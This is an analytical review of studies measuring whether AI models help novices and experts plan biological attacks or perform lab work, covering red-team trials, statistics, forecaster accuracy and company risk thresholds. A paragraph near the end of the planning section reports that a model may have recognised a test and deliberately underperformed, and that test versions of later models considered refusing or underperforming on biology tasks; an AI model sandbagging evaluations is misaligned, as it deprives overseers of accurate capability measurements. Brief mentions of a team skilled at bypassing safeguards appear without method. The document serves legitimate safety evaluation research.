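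An early study of chatbots also lacked a comparison group that used only the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence, describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers who ran it concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, but the students might have found the same information with a search engine.

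### Twelve teams at RAND

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), added a comparison group without AI. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, with seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023.

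Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. This penalises lopsided plans. One plan that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations got 2.37 overall, below the ordinary average of about 2.9.

| Access | Teams | Average score out of 9 |
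|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower than those without. A gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if AI made no difference. None of the plans was good enough to support an effective attack.

With only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues estimate that it could have detected a change of about 1 point. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. They nevertheless conclude that these models could not help people plan a biological attack. That conclusion rests more on the low scores of all the plans and the records of what the models told people than on the comparison between teams with and without AI.

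Refusals also affected the result. Model A declined to answer many detailed questions, so its teams went back to searching the internet. Model B refused less often, but its teams lost time getting answers out of it and checking them. The study therefore tested the models together with their safeguards. This is the right test for a public chatbot, but it provides little evidence about a model whose safeguards an attacker has removed.

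Three extra teams, all with AI and working on the same scenario, showed how much a plan's score depends on who writes it. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Only four experts assessed that plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the range among these three teams was far larger than the average difference between teams with AI and teams without it. Mouton and colleagues attribute the top team's score mainly to careful reading of published research, with little help from the model.

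### A hundred people at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, got GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent so that the answers would not combine into a usable plan.

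Experts who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. On average, biologists with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than biologists without it. Students with access scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher than those without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time.

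Whether the results were statistically significant depended on how OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. A study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so OpenAI required stronger evidence for each one. If the correction covered all 50 comparisons (five measures, five tasks and two groups), each would need a p-value below 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, this stricter threshold raises the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting from about 0.7 to about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people). OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that difference.

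A strict correction prevents false alarms, but OpenAI points out that missing a real danger may be much worse for a warning system. Choosing total accuracy in advance as the only main outcome would have avoided most of this problem.

The biologists' larger gain could come from their knowledge, from a more compliant model, or from both, so it does not show that AI helps experts more. They used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the biologists'.

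The two studies' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. RAND's range of plausible effects includes modest gains like those OpenAI found, although the studies used different scales. Both tested models that are now more than three years old.

### Anthropic's trials and their shrinking control groups

Since then, most of the evidence has come from Anthropic. Its *Frontier Red Team* page describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They had either basic internet resources or the internet plus a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the Claude 4 trial had groups of eight to ten people and that Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group.

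Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks, published with the model) describes a later trial with stricter scoring. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders used a 96-point scheme that included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

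Anthropic reports that the 12 people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six with only the internet. The overall scores are in a chart. One review gives them as 0.64 of the available points with the model and 0.37 without it, but *Section 2*, a summary of the card, puts the control group at 0.27. The chart also includes an older trial with its own control group, which may explain the disagreement. The gap is large on either reading, but the trial had only 18 participants.

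None of those 12 people produced a complete protocol. Their protocols had 4.3 critical failures on average, and the best had two. If success means a protocol that would work, nobody succeeded with AI, even though the scores had risen a great deal.

Later trials had smaller control groups or apparently none:

| Trial | People with AI | Internet-only group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, acquisition plans (2025) | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | About 2.5 times the control group's score |
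| Mythos Preview, virology protocol (2026) | 12 | 6 | Better protocols, but none complete |
| Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenarios (2026) | 10 | None described | No plan both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed |
| Mythos 5, chemical plans (2026) | 7 | 3 | Uplift mostly "moderate"; plausible on paper but with unsolved physical problems |
| Mythos 5, catastrophic scenarios (2026) | 15, in five teams | None described | Critical gaps in every plan |

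Three people are too few for a useful control group. If one of them is unusually weak or bored, the AI will look much more helpful than it is. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic calls the uplift in the chemical trial "significant". With seven people using AI and three working without it, a standard test that ranks the scores could detect a difference only if nearly everyone with AI beat everyone without it.

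For the newer Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on experts who worked with the model and then rated how much it helped, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. These ratings are opinions, because nobody compared work done with the model to work done without it.

Anthropic made this change because it already applies stronger safeguards to these models and now mainly wants to know whether they can replace a world-leading specialist, not whether they are more useful than a search engine. For that purpose it also runs a harmless exercise in which biologists and AI specialists design a defence against a crop disease. With Mythos 5, two of three teams without a plant disease specialist outscored all three teams that had one. But no team worked without AI. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days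 instead of 16 hours. At eight hours a day, that would make the teams about 36 times faster, but this figure depends entirely on the graders' guess.

There is no comparable evidence for the models of Anthropic's competitors. The Future of Life Institute looked at seven developers in July 2025 and found human uplift trials only at Anthropic. A year later, Anterola and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still the only developer running expert uplift trials, and that outsiders could not replicate them. The biology results in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro come mainly from tasks the model does alone. Such tests measure the model's knowledge but not how much better a person does with the model than with the internet.

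### Novices and biology questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report a larger result from people who were not planning an attack. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Some participants could use several leading models from 2025, while others could use only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

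Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, which is about three and a half times as high. The study's best-known figure, 4.16, is often read as the increase in accuracy, but it is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The gain is large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small one. On three of the four sets where Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts without AI, the novices with AI did better than the experts.

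Only ten people answered the short-answer questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. This design prevents differences in talent between groups from distorting the result, but ten people cannot represent novices in general. Another 47 people with science backgrounds did the longer tasks, each usually in only one condition.

The exception, a long virology design task, matters most for attack planning because it was the closest of the eight to writing a plan. People with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI didn't help because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, much of what AI adds is finding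 the right source, which a patient attacker could do without AI. RAND's highest-scoring team also got its result mostly from published papers.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures when it wrote the virology protocol by itself, slightly fewer than the people it assisted. A trial with human participants can therefore underestimate the help available to an attacker who lets the model do the planning.

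### Does a better plan mean a likelier attack?

Nobody has tested whether higher-scoring plans are more likely to succeed, because that would require carrying out the plans. There are good reasons to doubt that a higher score means a better chance of success.

Average scores can misrepresent uplift because a point does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. On RAND's scale, a plan that scores 2 is extremely unlikely to succeed, and a plan that scores 8 is likely to succeed. If AI raises ten plans from 2 to 3, the average rises by one point, but all ten would still almost certainly fail. If it instead raises one plan from 2 to 8 and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average rises by only 0.6, but one plan is now likely to succeed. A government would worry more about the second case, even though the average shows less uplift.

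OpenAI partly dealt with this by also counting the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10. On most tasks, more people with GPT-4 than without it reached that score, but again the differences were not significant. OpenAI's scoring also gave no credit for an advanced step to people who had missed an earlier step it depended on.

Anthropic's count of critical failures is better still, because one fatal error can ruin an otherwise excellent plan. But a real attacker might notice the error and fix it. If an attacker has an even chance of fixing each error, independently of the others, the chance of fixing all of them is 0.8% for a plan with seven fatal errors and 6% for a plan with four. If the attacker fixes only one error in ten, the chances are one in ten million and one in ten thousand, so both plans are practically hopeless. The value of a better plan therefore depends on the skill of the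 person using it, which these studies don't measure.

Higher scores can also reflect better presentation. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer, more detailed answers, and suggested that people with only the internet may have found the same details without writing them down. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear. Graders who recognise this style can also guess who had AI, even if they weren't told.

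### Graders, volunteers and reluctant models

Mouton and colleagues report that their eight experts mostly agreed from the start and changed their scores only modestly after discussion. But experts can agree and still be wrong, as can referees in a wargame.

The experts also overlap between studies. Two of RAND's eight experts were affiliated with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which wrote OpenAI's tasks and graded the answers. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024 and later graded plans for Anthropic. If these specialists overrate a certain kind of plan, the error could affect most of the evidence.

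In other cases the experts disagree widely. Two of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, accepts Anthropic's conclusion about the model but criticises Anthropic for relying on so few people's opinions. With only three ratings, replacing one chemist could substantially change the overall result.

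The volunteers differ from attackers in effort as well as motive. RAND's team members had other deadlines, and one team used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario. OpenAI's participants, who had all passed a criminal background check, typically finished in about three of their five hours. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in the written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to keep going.

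Measured uplift could grow or shrink if participants put in more effort. A determined group might learn to get much more help from a model than volunteers do in a day. But a determined group without AI might reach the same plan after a year of reading, in which case the AI would only have saved time. With a fixed deadline, researchers can't distinguish saving time from making a new plan possible, because a team that works faster will have a better plan when time runs out. They could instead let both groups continue until their plans stop improving, and record how long that takes.

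The model may also underperform deliberately. In Anthropic's virology trial, people using Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have recognised the test and held back. Each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so chance or the schedule could also explain the difference. But Anthropic found that its test versions of Mythos 5 and 5.1 tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small share of biology tasks, even after it had removed their safeguards.

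### What about the rest of the attack?

Peppin and colleagues object more broadly that an attacker with good information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as some of the Munich participants also argued. They found no study that connected better information to success at the later stages of an attack, and they recommend studying every stage. From the studies available in 2024, they concluded that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet.

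OpenAI's own findings support the first part of this argument. Its participants found detailed instructions online more easily than the researchers had expected, yet a database cited by Mouton and colleagues lists only 36 attacks with biological weapons among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. This suggests that something other than a lack of information usually stops people, though the rarity of attacks may partly reflect a lack of interest.

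Uplift in planning matters much less if planning usually succeeds without AI. Suppose the planning step already succeeds 80% of the time without AI, and the remaining steps succeed 1% of the time. Perfect planning would raise the chance of the whole attack only from 0.8% to 1%. If planning succeeds only 10% of the time without AI, perfect planning would make the attack ten times as likely, raising its chance from 0.1% to 1%. Scores from a planning study can't show which case is closer to the truth.

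The second part of the critique holds up less well now. Peppin and colleagues treated a lack of significant differences as evidence of little uplift, but the RAND study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Models have also improved greatly since then. The Mythos Preview trial and Zhang and colleagues' study both found significant gains over using the internet alone, so it is no longer true that the controlled studies show no uplift on written tasks. Peppin and colleagues' central objection still stands, because neither study shows what happens when someone tries to use the answers.

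Defenders of planning studies can also point out that the studies don't need to measure the whole risk to be useful. OpenAI described its study as a "tripwire" that would signal a need for further tests. A planning trial takes days, while a laboratory trial can take months, so it makes sense to run the planning trial first. But if a trial could miss a moderate effect, finding nothing gives little reassurance. Small samples make such a miss more likely, and a control group of six people is not much larger than the four teams RAND had.

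Researchers could use harmless work to test whether plans that score higher succeed more often. Volunteers would write protocols for an ordinary laboratory procedure, with and without AI, and experts would score them in the usual way. Technicians who had not seen the scores would then follow each protocol exactly. If the high-scoring protocols worked no more often than the others, the scores would be poor evidence about attacks too. If they worked more often, researchers could estimate how much each extra point raises the chance of success, at least when a trained technician does the work. A novice may fail even with a perfect protocol. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns that the gap between describing a biological design and carrying it out is especially large for people without expertise. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance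 in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site had novices do laboratory work for eight weeks with or without AI.

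## How well does expert judgement match measured results?

When participants in a tabletop exercise say that AI would help terrorists make a weapon, they are giving an expert judgement. Nobody can check it against a record of AI-assisted biological attacks, but experts can also predict results that researchers then measure, such as how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. The Active Site trial is the best test of this kind so far, because 77 people forecast its outcome before they knew it. Most expected far more novices to succeed with AI than actually did.

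### Eight weeks at the bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report on 153 people who worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

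Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

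Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The researchers had expected something very different. To decide how many people to recruit, they had assumed success rates for each task, drawing on pilot tests and advice from experts:

| Task | Assumed, without AI | Assumed, with AI | Measured, without AI | Measured, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
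| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 59% | 86% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| *All three* | *19%* | *40%* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The researchers' assumed figure for growing cells without AI was almost exactly right, but AI seems to have helped with that task more than they assumed. Their largest error was about assembling DNA, where they expected AI to help most but it didn't raise the success rate at all.

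The last row also shows why forecasters shouldn't multiply average success rates. If success at each task were independent of the others, only about 1% of people without AI and 2% of those with it would have completed all three. The real shares were several times higher, partly because the same people tended to do well at several tasks, and partly because nobody could start on the virus before growing cells. A terrorist group that could pick its most capable novice would do better than these averages.

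### Three intervals

Nine successes leave a lot of room for chance. Summaries of the trial quote different ranges for its effect because Hong and colleagues estimated three different ratios, each dividing the success rate with AI by the rate without it:

| What the ratio describes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing all three, according to a statistical model that pools all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
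| A "typical" task of this kind, according to the same model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, puts the uplift for an average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 (second row). Other summaries quote the 1.42 in the third row, which applies to a single task rather than the whole sequence.

The observed ratio suggests that AI slightly hurt performance, while the modelled ratios suggest that it helped. They differ because the model also uses results from tasks that many more people completed, and the AI group did better on four of the five. The extra data makes the model's estimates less dependent on a few lucky people. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help predict results on another.

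All three intervals include 1, so the trial doesn't establish whether AI made a difference. By the formula used earlier for repeated games, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The evidence that AI helped is stronger for the intermediate steps. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A model that accounts for this gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

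An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also gave weak evidence that AI helps. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. After second attempts, the paper gives totals of four successes with AI and three without, but its counts for the group without AI add up to two.

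Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any help from AI is visible. Active Site's core sequence came close to this, but the result was still hard to interpret. Such a task works well if AI lets many people succeed. If AI helps only a little, most participants fail with or without it, leaving too few successes to compare.

### What the forecasters expected

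*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the wet lab study would complete the three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
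|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| *Measured* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* | *−1.4 points* | *0.8* |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The differences and ratios in the table compare medians, so they only approximate the uplift a typical forecaster expected.

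The trial was too small to measure the uplift precisely, but it was large enough to show that many of these forecasts were wrong. Allowing for chance, the true success rate for people like these could have been as high as about 13% with AI and 14% without it. The overall forecast of 12% without AI is therefore reasonable, but the 27% forecast with AI is far too high, and the superforecasters' 16% is a little too high. The virologists' forecasts were well outside the range both with and without AI.

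For uplift alone, the forecasts fit the results when expressed as ratios but not as differences. All the expected differences were too large for the observed 95% interval, which runs from about 10 points lower with AI to about 7 points higher, although the superforecasters' was only just outside. All the expected ratios lie inside the observed interval of 0.24 to 2.62, and the virologists' ratio of 1.3 matches the modelled estimate for the core sequence. Their biggest mistake was about what novices can do in eight weeks, with or without AI, rather than how much AI multiplies novices' chances.

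A ratio is a poor measure of danger without the baseline success rate. Someone who thinks that novices succeed 30% of the time and that AI raises this by a third would expect AI to add 10 successes per 100 attempts. If the real baseline is 6.6%, the same ratio adds about two.

### Were the virologists really worse?

None of the differences between groups of forecasters was statistically significant. The clearest was between virologists and everyone else in the forecasts for people with AI, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts to see how stable the ranking was, superforecasters gave the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples, but the order could still be partly luck.

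Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists was among them, which would have about a 1.5% chance of happening if accuracy were unrelated to group. This is a little stronger evidence that the virologists did worse on this trial, although the cut-off at 15 people was arbitrary.

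One possible reason is that virologists rarely see complete beginners working without help. The students they meet have usually chosen biology and have a supervisor who notices their mistakes. Virologists may also forget how hard it was to learn what is now routine.

Experts also had some reason to expect a lot from AI. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, notes in an essay for METR, which evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But those questions came from specialists who knew what to ask. A novice may leave out an important detail or fail to notice that the answer is wrong.

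Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than the AI group rated any single model. Players in a tabletop exercise about AI misuse are in much the same position as the group without AI, because they have to imagine how useful a chatbot would be.

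### Skill or bad advice?

The result seemed to support the Munich participants who had stressed tacit knowledge. If novices get instructions from AI but still can't carry them out, a better chatbot won't help much.

A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks weakens this explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes work by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them. The original trial recorded that 56 people with AI had requested the right materials and that only 12 of them completed the task, which looks like a 21% success rate at the practical part.

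But many of these people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Choosing the right pieces required only analysis, and the AI models had often given wrong advice about it.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who did choose correctly, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that better advice could have raised the success rate considerably without improving anyone's lab skills.

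Jia, Bostock and Mak argue more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that experts treat very different skills as one barrier. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. These estimates are themselves expert judgements, based on the writers' laboratory experience. The trial supports the first estimate, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, but at eight weeks it was too short to test the second.

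An expert could have predicted the low success rate correctly for the wrong reason. Someone who forecast 5% because "novices can't do laboratory work" would have scored well, but would probably have been wrong about novices' ability to grow cells and might miss a real increase once models give better advice. Exercises should record participants' reasons as well as their forecasts.

### What should exercise organisers do differently?

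Organisers have good reasons for usually inviting specialists. A virologist knows which materials an attacker would need, which steps often fail and what a hospital would see first. But the forecasts give some reason to doubt that a virologist also knows how often a novice would succeed. In Green and Armstrong's studies, experience didn't make experts more accurate at predicting conflicts either.

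An exercise could have specialists describe the steps and likely mistakes, then have people with good forecasting records use that description to estimate the chances of success. Collecting private estimates of how novices would do with and without AI, which the Munich exercise did not do, would also show whether a worrying answer comes from a high opinion of AI or of novices.

Organisers could also ask a few questions whose answers researchers know but participants don't, such as the success rates from a little-known laboratory trial. Participants who do badly on those questions might still be right about a terrorist group, but readers of the report would know to trust their estimates less.

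It is harder to say what group discussion would add. The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together in a second survey, taken after they had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions. Both the new evidence and the other forecasters' views may have contributed to that agreement. Players in a tabletop exercise get no new measurements, so if they come to agree, they may simply have persuaded one another.

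The forecasts also give reason for caution about Anthropic's studies that used expert opinion in place of a control group. The experts in those studies had seen the model or its work, while the forecasters had not watched the trial. But the experts still had to estimate what would have happened without AI, and when the virologists in the survey did so, their estimates of this were far off.

### One trial is a small test

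All 77 forecasters in the survey predicted the same trial. If a single decision made the tasks unusually hard, such as giving no instructions, it could have made every forecast look too high. The trial had more than one outcome, but they all depended on the same novices, laboratory and models. Green's studies have the same problem, because their hundreds of forecasts concerned only eight conflicts.

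We therefore can't use the result to correct other forecasts, for example by halving whatever uplift an expert predicts. These forecasters expected too much of AI, but Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on standard tests have recently risen faster than most forecasters expected. An organiser who routinely discounts experts' warnings could miss the point at which they become correct.

The forecasters also each answered a survey alone, and their question was precise, with a fixed number of weeks and a clear definition of success. Participants in a tabletop exercise usually work together on less precise questions. They might do better than the forecasters because they can share information, or worse because a claim like "AI lowers the barriers to biological weapons" is too vague for anyone to prove wrong.

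The question was also limited to novices. Virologists might be much better at predicting how AI would help a trained biologist, since they work with such people, but nobody has tested this. This matters for scenarios like the Munich exercise, where the fictional group had its own virologists.

### Would real attackers do better?

The trial is itself a simulation of an attacker, so its external validity is open to the same questions as that of a wargame. Several features could make it underestimate what AI offers a real attacker:

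- *Time.* Participants had about 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home. A determined group could keep going for a year.
- *Skill with AI.* Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it.
- *Help from others.* Participants worked alone and could not post questions on forums or send emails. Terrorist groups can divide the work.
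- *Motive.* Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Nobody was committed to a cause, and 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, which counted as failures.

The first, third and fourth of these could also raise success without AI, so they don't necessarily increase uplift. Skill with AI affects only the people who have access to AI. But using AI more intensively did not predict success at growing cells, so more practice with the same models might not have made much difference.

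Other features probably made the work easier than a real attack. The laboratory was fully equipped, and participants did not have to buy or hide anything, or handle a dangerous pathogen. The DNA task was simpler than its real equivalent, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. The models also answered questions that a public chatbot might have refused. A 5% success rate in the trial therefore doesn't mean 5% of novice terrorists could make a virus.

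METR's Righetti concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate AI's real effects on biological work. Righetti says the possibility that they understate them is important for safety testing, because users take time to learn what a model can do and other developers may build better tools on top of it. Righetti thinks such trials may deserve more weight than other evidence but should not replace it. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

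Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Active Site measured whether novices could carry out the work, not whether they could write the protocol, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. In the Active Site trial, four people with AI did so, but so did five people without it.

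### The next trials

The models in the Active Site trial are well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Two months earlier, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relied on the 2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory.

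Forecasters who had seen the first result expected a repeat to give a similar one. Their median forecast for people with AI was 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, only one more than in 2025. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant. The forecasters had expected too much the first time and may now be staying too close to the old result. The analysis of the models' mistakes appeared later, so it could not have influenced their forecasts.

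*Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, from the UVA School of Data Science, describes a planned study of people with more experience. Researchers will recruit about 150 advanced biology students and randomly assign them to use either a leading AI model or a web search. The students will write or correct protocols for harmless experiments. Specialists will score each protocol and then try it in a laboratory, without knowing who wrote it. This would show whether higher-scoring protocols work more often, which the attack-planning studies could not. But because the specialists will do the laboratory work, the study won't show whether AI makes the students better at it.

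Cyberattack trials could also test expert forecasts. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the AI Security Institute in which 157 people with limited skills attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A cyber trial can use the same kind of task that an attacker would face, whereas a biology trial has to replace the dangerous parts. If researchers asked security experts to predict the results of such trials in advance, they could see whether specialists also overestimate novices when the work is done on a computer.

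Righetti wants in-depth trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which companies kept releasing new models. Repeats should be quicker, and adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are there. Collecting experts' forecasts before each trial would cost little more. Even at two trials a year, it would take four years to test those forecasts against eight separate results, the number of conflicts in Green's main comparison.

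## How do exercise findings enter decisions about AI risk thresholds?

An AI company with a trial result, expert ratings and a report from a tabletop exercise still has to decide whether its model needs stronger safeguards. It compares the evidence with a capability threshold, which it has usually written itself. Experts make judgements at every stage, from choosing which threats to test to ruling on a particular model. The companies document many of these judgements but rarely mention tabletop exercises or wargames.

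### Four sets of thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. The table shortens the wording of both and adds the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Company | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Non-novel weapons:* significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds. *Novel weapons:* replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team | No separate threshold | Tests by the company and outsiders, and other evidence "as appropriate" |
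| OpenAI | *High:* gives novices meaningful help with known threats. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or builds a threat without human help | *High:* removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Automated tests, expert red-teaming, consultations, laboratory studies |
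| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to do the same | Early-warning tests meant to trip before the threshold |
| Meta | *High:* significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario. *Critical:* uniquely enables it | Same | Threat modelling, then tests of the model |

Some of these definitions specify a control condition. OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a new model can meet the threshold without being any more useful than the one before it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons similarly uses a baseline of a team with nothing better than the AI models of 2023. Exercise participants who compare a new model with last year's chatbot are therefore using the wrong baseline for both thresholds.

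The definitions set no minimum size for the effect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. About 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial. If 20% did so in a later trial, OpenAI would still have to decide whether the help was "meaningful". Google DeepMind's wording requires even more judgement, because expected harm depends on the whole risk chain.

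The trial's novices resemble the people in Anthropic's lower threshold. The fictional group in the Munich exercise, with its money and trained virologists, is closer to the team in the higher one. The higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. To meet it, a model must let the team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred top specialists. The Munich script didn't include whether the group could have succeeded without such a specialist.

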